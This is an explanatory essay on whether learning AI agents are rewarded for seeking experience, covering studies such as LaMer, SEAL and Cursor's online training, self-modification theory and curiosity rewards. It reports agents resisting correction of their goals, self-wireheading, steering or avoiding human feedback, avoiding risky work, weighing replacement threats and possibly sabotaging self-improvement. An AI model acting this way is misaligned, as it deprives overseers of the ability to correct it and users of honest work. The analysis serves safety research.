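Only learners with more than 60% accuracy showed the effect. Below that level, population-based training caused less change in the users than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive. A test on a weak system could therefore miss an incentive that a stronger system would act on.

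The simulation makes users change under any recommender by design, so the experiment measures only how much more they change because of the outer loop. This is another case of investment in the environment, because the recommender benefits from a more predictable audience.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a way to hide the incentive again, called context swapping. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, moving each learner to another copy after every action. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop compares the learners. A learner that cooperates then raises the next learner's reward instead of its own, and the cooperator's rank falls.

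Context swapping worked in the game and in the prediction test, where it brought behaviour close to that of plain learners. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping didn't work in the news simulation. Population-based training still changed the users about as much as it did without swapping, and when population-based training wasn't used, swapping mainly made the task harder to learn. The researchers think the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so the best recommendation in one copy may be a poor one in another.

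Context swapping would also do little to reduce investment in ability. It separates a learner from the environment it has changed, but the learner keeps its weights and memories. If one coding agent has tidied a program and another has learned a language, only the first loses its investment when they swap projects. To hide the incentive to learn, a designer would have to erase or swap what the agents had learned, which defeats the purpose of a continual learner. A shorter credit horizon is another possible safeguard, but an outer loop undermined it in the game against one's past self.

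### Reward across several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained agents in the opposite situation, where the environment resets but the agent's memory doesn't. Their method, LaMer, lets an LLM agent attempt the same task up to three times, stopping once it succeeds. After each failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. Its past attempts and reflections stay in its context.

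Each action gets credit for the rest of its own attempt and for all later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward from all of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much each later attempt counts. Training maximises the expected value of $G_0^{(0)}$, the total from the start of the first attempt. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ were 0, only the first attempt would count in that total. The default was 0.6, so a success on the second attempt counts 0.6 times as much as one on the first, and one on the third 0.36 times as much.

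The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, in four text environments: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; MineSweeper, a game about finding hidden mines; Webshop, a simulation of online shopping; and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The table compares LaMer with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods in three of these environments. It shows the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three.

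| | Ordinary, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | Ordinary, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper, the LaMer agent was about 8 percentage points behind the ordinary agent after one attempt and 19 ahead after three. The later gain outweighs the early loss at a discount factor of 0.6, where a success on the first, second or third attempt is worth 1, 0.6 or 0.36. The LaMer agent then averages 0.60 per task and the ordinary agent 0.54.

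A lower success rate at first doesn't prove that the agent was exploring, since LaMer also puts less emphasis on first attempts. But the LaMer agents did try a wider variety of action sequences than the ordinary ones, and they made good use of what they found. The untrained model tried an even wider variety but rarely succeeded.

The reflections are a clearer case of investment. Writing one earns no immediate reward, so LaMer uses the reward from the next attempt to train the agent to write them. When the researchers kept past attempts in the context but left out the reflections, success in Sokoban fell from 55.9% to 34.8%. Keeping only the reflections worked slightly better than keeping both.

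Giving later attempts more weight didn't always help. A weighting factor of 0.6 gave the best results in Sokoban and Webshop, while a higher factor, such as 0.9, helped in MineSweeper. LaMer trained on the same number of attempts as ordinary reinforcement learning but took about twice as long because its attempts have to run one after another.

LaMer is evidence about investment in the agent's own ability, because the environment returns to its starting state for each attempt and only the context carries over. What the agent learns about one arrangement of mines is of little use on another, but the habit of exploring lasts because training stores it in the weights.

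This habit helped in some unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained agents on four kinds of household chore and tested them on two others. The LaMer agent succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks that involved moving two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

The agent never chose between tasks. To reward an agent for choosing an instructive task, a designer would have to add up reward across related tasks, such as successive bugs in the same program.

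### Rewarding a model for teaching itself

LaMer's agents keep their lessons in context, but it is also possible to reward a model for improving its own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, did this with a system called SEAL. It gives a model some new information and asks it to write a self-edit, which is material for its own training. The system trains the model on the self-edit and then tests it:

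$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE}), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better than } \theta \text{ on the test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$\mathrm{SE}$ is the self-edit, and $\mathrm{SFT}$ is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the model more likely to produce the text of the self-edit. The model receives the reward $r$ for writing the self-edit. Over many rounds, it learns to write material that it learns well from.

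In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read passages from SQuAD, a collection of texts with questions about them, and listed their implications. It then answered the questions without seeing the passages. The researchers sampled five self-edits for each of 50 passages, trained the model to produce the most effective ones, and repeated the process once.

The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this training and only 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding implications the model had written without any reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 39.7%, and SEAL raised it to 47.0%. So of the 13.5 points that SEAL added to training on the passage alone, 6.2 came from having the model write study material and 7.3 from rewarding material that worked. Material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. When the model trained on 200 passages together, the reward made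 less difference, with 43.8% for SEAL and 41.0% for self-written material without reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tried SEAL on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. The model chose how to transform the example puzzles and which training settings to use. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but on only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because they knew the small model could solve them with suitable training.

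SEAL is the most direct evidence here that training can reward a model for investing in its own ability, because a self-edit is useful only for what the model can do after training on it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI, describes SEAL as two connected learning processes, one that updates the model and one that improves how it writes the updates. The overview also covers MemRL, which keeps the model's weights fixed and uses feedback to improve its choice of which stored memories to retrieve. This feedback rewards an agent for using experience well rather than for seeking it out.

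SEAL's model decided how to study each passage, but the researchers supplied the passages and the tests. The reward covered only the test result after a single update, so it didn't count what the model forgot. When the model studied a series of passages, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising such losses and letting the model write its own test questions. They also imagine models that decide when to update their weights. One obstacle is that each self-edit takes 30–45 seconds to evaluate, because the system has to train and test a model.

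SEAL's model also relied on instructions from the researchers, such as one to list the implications of a passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) had a model write these instructions itself and choose settings such as the learning rate. In one version, the model had no record of its earlier attempts, while in the other it could see the two best and two worst sets of instructions so far, which at first were four sets from the original SEAL work.

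The model reached at most 28.7% on SQuAD questions without the record. With it, the model reached 45.1% after two rounds of training, then fell to 36.5% after four. The best human instructions, which were to rewrite the passage in several ways, gave 50.3% before any of this training, though they also became less effective with each round. These scores aren't directly comparable with SEAL's, because the follow-up used a different model, Qwen3-8B, and left the original passage out of the training material.

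The model soon stopped trying new approaches. It wrote five sets of instructions per round, and in the version with the record their average similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.98. It had settled on a mixture of the two best human examples. Cheong and colleagues suggest that a system like this may need an explicit push towards novelty. The short credit horizon may be part of the problem. The training kept only instructions that helped immediately, so an unusual approach that did badly at first but led to a better one later would get no credit.

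### Retraining on live use

At least one company retrains commercial models on interactions with users. Cursor does this with Composer and with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

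$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and whether it can lead to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next update. The credit horizon is much shorter, because the reward depends mainly on whether the user accepts a particular suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of this kind of training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user hasn't accepted it within 10 seconds.

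Composer's horizon is longer. Jackson and colleagues write that it receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a new version can follow every five hours. The rewards they describe come from users' reactions to what the model just did, so an edit that gave the next version something useful to learn from would earn nothing extra for that. An incentive to seek instructive work may exist, since the next version learns from what this one does, but training with this kind of reward cannot reveal it.

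At one point, the reward led Composer to avoid difficult work. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. An agent that avoids risky edits also misses the chance to learn which ones would have worked.

The credit horizon may soon get longer. Cursor expects agents to work in the background on longer tasks, with users checking on them every few hours or less. It is adapting its training to this. If users judge the finished job, an agent can get credit for spending the first hour learning how an unfamiliar program works. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, where the same lesson would be useful more often. Other companies are selling similar ideas. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* advertises agents that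 learn from every task, failure and correction.

### Keeping the versions that improve

Developers also act as an outer loop when they choose which version of an agent to keep. Cursor checks new versions of Composer for regressions before releasing them. This favours versions that perform well now, with no added advantage for one that will learn faster. If a developer instead compared versions after a month of learning, as in the earlier example of fifty variants, the choice could reward investment in later ability, whether or not the developer intended it.

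Whether training rewards this investment depends on how the developer compares versions of the agent. Suppose one version always takes routine tasks and scores 10 on each, while another scores 6 on its first task and 11 on every later one. By total score, the second version takes five later tasks to get ahead. By latest score, it is ahead after one, because the 4 points it gave up on the first task no longer count. In the game against an agent's past self, population-based training also used only the last reward in each interval. If the developer ranks versions by how much they have improved, a low first score helps a version rank higher.

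This kind of selection can work only if the versions differ in how they seek experience and copying preserves those differences. If the developer keeps only the data and trains a new model from scratch, that model may not seek experience in the same way.

Some research systems automate the choice. Cheong and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley Gödel Machine. These systems use language models to propose changes to programs or agents, and they build on an archive of earlier results. The models' weights stay frozen, so improvements come from changes to the programs or scaffolds. A scaffold that had its agent do work it could learn from could spread this way, if the evaluation came late enough for the agent to benefit.

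The evidence for selection by developers is weaker than for LaMer or SEAL. Cursor selects versions of a learning agent through its release process, but that process isn't known to have favoured versions that seek experience.

### Planning for a memory that lasts

An agent could also invest in its ability because it understands its own situation. Claude Code has a lasting memory, and Hornstein mentions in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT also remembers details about its users. An agent that knows it has such a memory and will work on one program for months could decide that an extra hour studying the code is worthwhile.

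An agent may invest in learning even if its training gave no credit for results beyond a single task. A model can learn to plan from long tasks, or from the many examples of planning in human writing, and apply this skill to its own future work. But the agent might also treat the current task as all that matters, even though its memory will last beyond it.

This kind of investment depends on what the agent expects, so a user could, without changing the weights, remove the reason for it by saying that the notes will be deleted tonight.

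## Why an agent might decline to learn

Even an agent that expects to keep what it learns may have a reason not to learn it, because some learning changes what an agent wants. Good's theorem excludes this problem by assuming that the agent's goals stay the same. Without that assumption, the agent has to consider what its later self will do with the new knowledge.

In the earlier 10-versus-6 example, the novel task adds 1 to every later reward. Suppose there is also a chance $q$ that the novel task changes the agent's goals so much that its later work is worth nothing by its present ones. If $N$ tasks follow and the agent doesn't discount them, the novel task is the better choice when

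$$6 + 11N(1-q) > 10 + 10N, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad N(1-11q) > 4.$$

If learning carries a 5% risk of turning the agent towards the wrong goals, the agent needs nine later tasks instead of five to make learning worthwhile. If the risk is one in eleven or higher, no number of later tasks is enough, because a longer future also gives the changed agent more time to pursue those goals.

### Judging the future by present goals

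Omohundro argued that agents will tend to protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. In their model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that sets the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, and the changes it chooses depend on how it calculates the value of an action.

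| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to changes in itself, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals |

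Suppose an agent's job is to win at chess, and a bug in the program lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement and then has no reason to play well. A realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, so it keeps its original utility function.

The realistic agent values an action $a$ after a history $h$ as

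$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(h') + \gamma V_u^{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

where $h'$ is the history after the action, $u$ is the agent's present utility function and $\pi'$ is the policy that the action puts in place. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent starts out choosing optimally by this formula, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. It may still rewrite itself to run faster.

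Under the theorem, a realistic agent preserves its original goals even if they are bad. It would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers had meant that function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent would want to modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop exploring if its exploration rules lowered its expected utility.

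Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history, so an agent that finds a server unreliable and then avoids it is still following the same policy. The theorem therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid learning facts.

An agent that chooses its own training data can change how it would respond to the same history. A realistic agent would choose data that helped its later self achieve its present goals, and it would avoid data likely to change those goals. For example, an agent that wants to give customers accurate advice might decline to train on transcripts of successful sales calls because, although they would make it more persuasive, they might also make it care less about accuracy. A hedonistic agent would prefer data that gave it goals that were easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues assume that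 the agent knows what each change will do, but an LLM agent would usually have to guess how a batch of data would affect it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it doesn't. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it stops pursuing the goal only once it no longer has it. A critic in the paper's online discussion gives the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose her desire to do so unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks she would be irrational not to press it, since she still wants a blue wall when she makes the choice. A realistic agent would press the button, because it judges what happens on the second day by the goal it has on the first. If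 Southan and colleagues are right, rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will judge the future this way, so its design or training would have to make it do so.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People fear highly capable AI because it might have goals that conflict with theirs and the ability to pursue them. An AI deciding whether to build or become a more capable system has the same reason to fear the result.

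Salib argues that the AI couldn't avoid the problem by training the improved system on its own objective, because the goals a system learns in training can differ from the objective its designers used. Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has always made them by bending metal and has come to value bending. It trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's goals it is wasting metal. The first AI can copy the objective, which is written in code, but its learned goals are spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret.

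Salib describes a real system that learned the wrong goal in a similar way. Its designers rewarded it for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the designers moved the system to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Fear of a more capable successor with different goals would keep an AI from improving itself only if it recognised the danger before it learned to align the successor's goals with its own. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, because most people can understand it but nobody has solved alignment. He expects the ability to improve AI to come between the two. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs had their way, until they could improve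 themselves safely. Competition might push them to improve anyway, but he thinks they could cooperate more easily than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show each other their code.

One reply is that an agent can become more capable without changing its goals. It can learn facts, get a better search tool or run on faster hardware. Salib agrees that better hardware is fairly low-risk, although he thinks a very large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities. He is more worried about copying. For example, if an AI wants to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends, an exact copy would compete with it.

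An agent could also make small changes, test each one on a copy and keep a backup. It would have to run the tests before adopting a change, because an agent with new goals would have no reason to restore the old ones. Tests can miss changes that appear only in unfamiliar situations, but they can still be useful. In the example at the start of this section, reducing the risk from 10% to 5% makes the novel task worthwhile if at least nine tasks follow.

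Competition can make a larger risk of goal change acceptable. Salib points out that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose the novel task carries a 10% risk of changing the agent's goals, but declining it carries a 10% risk that the developer immediately replaces the agent with one that has other goals. If five tasks follow, the novel task is then the better choice, which it never was without the threat of replacement.

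An AI may not get to decide whether to improve itself. A comment on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* accepts that an AI may be unable to build a stronger one that shares its values, but argues that developers will have AIs improve themselves anyway, and that this has in some ways already started. An AI's reluctance would matter only if it could refuse or deliberately do the work badly.

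*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues, contrary to Salib, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like. Even if Salib is right, an AI that found a way to preserve its goals while improving itself would no longer have this reason for restraint, whether or not those goals were good for people.

### Small errors that grow

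Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. At the start, such an agent's expected discounted utility is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. If each step gives a utility between 0 and 1, the expected loss from step $t$ onwards, measured at that step, can be as large as about

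$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The second term is the most utility the agent could get from that point on. The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of 1 at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}$ at the start, so the agent can accept very large losses in the distant future and still fall only $\epsilon$ short by its initial calculation.

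With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can get at most 10 from any step onwards. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, or 1% of this, the limit on the loss is 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 2.36 at step 31. From step 45, the agent can lose everything. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which each policy chooses the next one. With these numbers, the agent would act correctly at every step up to 44 and incorrectly at every step after that. Discounted to the first step, the loss from this failure is slightly less than 0.1.

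Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too low a discount factor, the ability to modify itself doesn't increase its maximum loss.

The exponential result from Tětek and colleagues describes how much an imperfect agent could deteriorate in the worst case, assuming nobody steps in to correct it. The loss matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. But designers often discount future rewards to make a calculation manageable, even if they want the agent to work well for years. A low discount factor makes useful lessons worth less to the agent and also gives it less reason to protect its later goals.

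Self-improvement can have drawbacks even if it leaves an agent's goals unchanged. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict between performing well now and being able to learn later. Some mathematical guarantees that a learner will generalise from limited data hold only if the complexity of its models is limited. An agent that keeps making its models more complex may no longer learn the right general lesson from a limited number of corrections. An agent that wants to keep learning therefore has reason to turn down some improvements.

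### Steering what it learns to want

Some designers want an agent to learn its goals while it works, for example by asking people what they want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent may try to influence the answer or avoid asking. It does this to end up with goals that are easy to achieve, whereas a realistic agent would do it to protect the goals it already has.

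In their example, a robot on a small grid can ask either parent whether it should be a banker or a doctor. If the answer is banker, it gets a reward of 10 for reaching a pile of money, and if the answer is doctor, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a stethoscope. Every move subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Until the robot asks, it treats the two answers as equally likely to be right.

Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the robot has learned this from experience. If it asks, it can earn less than 1. If it goes straight to the money without asking, it expects 5 (half of 10) minus the 0.1 penalty for one move, or 4.9. It therefore learns not to ask. Going to the money earns −0.1 under the reward function its parents would have given it, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

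If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the robot can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. In a simpler version without the grid, it asks the mother even if this reduces its reward by an extra 1, whichever career is right. It then gets 9, compared with 1 for asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the right answer in advance as the one the agent would have received under a set default policy. In the grid example, the default is to go and ask the mother. The robot then can't change the right answer by avoiding the question, and it learns to go straight to the stethoscope. But they warn that if people can change the learning process while the agent is running, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer it. For example, an agent that learns its goals from user feedback might direct its questions to the users who are easiest to please.

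### How deployment might change a language model's goals

The agents in these models can mostly predict how learning will affect their goals, but a deployed language model may not be able to. Experiments have found some loss of safe behaviour after self-training, but the broader claim that learning in deployment will change a model's goals is still supported mostly by argument. In 2026, researchers proposed three ways this could happen.

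One reason an agent might decline to learn is that its developers would lose control over how it generalises from its training. They can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but a model that keeps learning afterwards might train on whatever work people give it. The argument relies partly on a comparison with people. Someone paid by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and someone who works in sales may become more manipulative. Similarly, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged could come to care more about their attention than about helping them.

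Reflection might also change a model's goals. An agent deciding how to achieve something will sometimes ask whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, and might go on to question its main goals. It could then reinterpret several values as examples of one simpler value, as a person might move from everyday morality to the view that only total happiness matters. A continual learner can save such conclusions, whereas a model without lasting memory loses them when a session ends. Researchers disagree about how likely such goal changes are, because an agent can think carefully about how to do a job without questioning whether to do it.

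Goals might spread through shared memory. If one copy of an agent saves a note about what matters, other copies may read it and act on it. Goals that lead an agent to influence other copies would be especially likely to spread. People have reported chatbots encouraging users to share prompts that recreate a particular persona. In those cases users spread the prompts, but shared memory would let copies influence each other directly.

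All three are more worrying if updates can take a model far from the version its developers tested, and if people can't read what has changed. Notes in plain language are easier to check than changes to weights, but also easier to copy. None of these changes requires the agent to choose new goals, so even an agent that would refuse an obvious threat to its goals could change them by accident while seeking useful experience.

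### Which learning an agent has reason to avoid

An agent has the strongest reason to decline to learn when learning could change its goals in ways it can't check, such as when it retrains its weights on unfamiliar data or builds a more capable successor. This reason applies only if the agent cares how its later self will behave and has some say in the decision. An agent that learns its goals from people has a different reason to avoid certain lessons, and it may influence those lessons instead of refusing them.

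Most of what a coding agent learns from its work, such as where a program stores its settings, which commands work or how to use a new tool, is very unlikely to change what the agent wants. Notes about what the agent should value or whom it should trust are riskier, especially if other copies of the agent read them.

Fear that its goals will change gives an agent little reason to avoid the more instructive of two bugs. Even if its developer later trains it on the work, as Cursor does with Composer, one bug would be a tiny part of the data for each update.

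## Rewards for curiosity

An agent that learns only to achieve some other goal has to work out how each thing it learns will help. A designer can remove that need by rewarding the agent for the learning itself. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward because it depends on the agent's own learning rather than on success at an assigned task. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) compares two students with the same mathematics homework. The student who does it because it is interesting is intrinsically motivated, while the one who does it to get a good grade is not.

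Most designers care about the task too, so they add the two kinds of reward together:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $r_{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward, $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the reward for the task, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each one counts. The intrinsic reward helps most when task rewards are rare. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player scores only after a long sequence of correct moves, so an agent that starts out moving at random almost never scores. A bonus for finding something new lets the agent learn before it earns any points.

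### Three ways to reward learning

The simplest curiosity reward is for prediction error. Before each action, the agent predicts what it will observe next. It then acts, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and the observation:

$$r_t = \lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - F(\phi(s_t), a_t) \rVert$$

The state at step $t$ is $s_t$, the action is $a_t$, and $F$ is the network that makes the prediction. The function $\phi$ turns a raw observation, such as the pixels on a screen, into a shorter list of features. The system then trains $F$ on what happened, so familiar situations give less and less reward and the agent moves on. But if $F$ can never learn to predict something, the reward for it doesn't fade, and the agent has no reason to move on.

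A reward for information gain depends on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent needs a list of hypotheses $m$ about how its environment works, with a probability for each. After an observation $o$, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its reward is the divergence between its beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before:

$$r = \sum_m p(m \mid h, o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(m \mid h, o)}{p(m \mid h)}$$

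where $h$ is everything it had observed earlier. The result is in bits. An observation that leaves every probability where it was earns nothing, however surprising it is. The weakness of this reward is its cost, since no practical agent can list every hypothesis about a large program and update them all.

Learning progress is a change in performance. The system measures how well the agent does at an activity $g$, lets it practise, and measures again:

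$$r = C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)$$

Here $C_t(g)$ is the agent's competence at time $t$, such as its success rate, and $N$ is the amount of practice between the two measurements. Each measurement takes many attempts. The reward does not encourage an agent to persist with an activity that takes long practice before any improvement shows.

### The noisy TV

Suppose a coding agent can spend its spare time on one of three guessing exercises. It can predict test results for a program it knows well, predict which part of an unfamiliar program caused an error, or guess the next bit from a random number generator. The table shows how often it guesses right before and after practice, and what each reward would be. The information gain assumes that the agent starts with two equally likely explanations of how the unfamiliar program works, and that practice raises its confidence in one to 80%. The agent already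 understands the other two exercises as well as anyone could.

| | Accuracy | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar program | 95% → 95% | 5% → 5% | 0 points | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar program | 40% → 55% | 60% → 45% | 15 points | 0.28 bits |
| Random bits | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% | 0 points | 0 bits |

An agent rewarded for learning progress or information gain picks the unfamiliar program. An agent rewarded for prediction error also picks it at first, because it gets 60% of its guesses there wrong. Once its accuracy on the program passes 50%, the random bits give more reward, so it switches to them. It stays there because its error on the random bits will never fall.

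An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a screen of static because it can't predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Aubret and colleagues mention that random noise in a 3D environment has the same effect on such agents.

Noise can also mislead an agent that seeks learning progress if it measures that progress from too few samples. If the coding agent estimates its accuracy on random bits from 20 guesses at a time, two estimates will differ by about 13 points on average by chance, which is nearly as large as its real progress on the unfamiliar program. With 500 guesses at a time, the average difference falls below 3 points, but measurement takes far more of the agent's time.

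Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved exactly how surprise and information differ. For an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{expected information gain} + \text{noise},$$

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it saw. Noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its environment worked. Each random bit carries one bit of surprise, and all of it is noise.

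They also trained agents with different curiosity rewards. In one experiment, an agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and some places gave much noisier measurements than others. The agent rewarded for surprise learned to measure in the noisy places. Its reward rose during training while its data became less useful, and it ended up doing worse than an agent that chose at random. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the same reward worked almost perfectly until the researchers added a colour that scrambled the feedback, after which it also did worse than random choice.

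Two rewards for learning progress worked in both experiments. One, a new proposal, measures how much seeing a particular observation improves a model's predictions of everything that comes later. When each result depends only on the agent's choice and the unknown facts, this reward approaches information gain as the series of observations gets longer. It doesn't when each state depends on the one before, because seeing the current state helps an agent predict the next one even if it has learned nothing about how the environment works.

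### From early proposals to deep learning

The idea of measuring how much information an experiment is expected to provide goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed curiosity rewards for learning machines, first for prediction error and then for learning progress, which avoids rewarding unpredictable noise. From 2007, the roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues extended this work with systems that divided possible activities into regions and tracked learning progress in each. Later robots with this kind of reward learned to use tools in a few dozen hours of practice.

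Prediction error returned as a reward with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks to choose actions, because it takes little computation even with raw images. The main problem was then keeping noise out of the prediction. The intrinsic curiosity module, from 2017, predicts only features learned by a network trained to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. This network learns to ignore anything the agent doesn't influence. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with only this reward got through 30% of the first level. But the method doesn't necessarily filter out noise that the agent causes itself, for example by tossing a coin.

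Random network distillation, from 2018, rewards an agent for reaching new states. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network makes large errors on states it has rarely seen and small errors on familiar ones, so its error roughly measures how new a state is. The correct output for a given state is always the same, even if what happens next in the environment is random.

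### How MAGELLAN chooses what to practise

Learning progress is harder to use when there are thousands of possible goals, because an agent can't keep testing itself on all of them. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent predicts its own progress instead.

The agent uses Flan-T5, a model with 248 million weights, and acts in a text environment called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects. For example, the agent might have to "grow lion" in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow. It has to water the seed, feed the plant to the cow and then feed the cow to the lion, which takes at least ten actions. Without water in the scene, the goal is impossible, but the agent can't tell this from the instruction alone.

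There are almost 20 million such combinations. The main experiment used 25,000 of them. Of these, 80% were impossible and 16% only required the agent to pick something up. Growing plants accounted for 3.2%, growing herbivores for 0.7% and growing carnivores for 0.1%, or about 30 goals. An agent that practised goals at random would spend most of its time on goals it couldn't achieve.

MAGELLAN adds a second, separately trained version of the same language model, which reads a goal and estimates the agent's chance of success. The process has four steps:

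1. The agent attempts a goal and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
2. The system trains the estimator to predict the results of the agent's most recent attempts, up to 5,000 of them.
3. It compares the estimator's present prediction for each goal with the prediction from an older saved copy. The absolute difference is the estimated learning progress.
4. It picks the next goal at random, giving each goal a chance proportional to its estimated progress.

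Because the method uses the absolute difference, the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget. The agent chooses all of its goals uniformly at random at the start, and 20% of them later. The estimator also works for goals the agent has never tried, because the language model learns to represent similar goals in similar ways. If the agent gets better at growing carrots, the estimate for growing tomatoes changes too.

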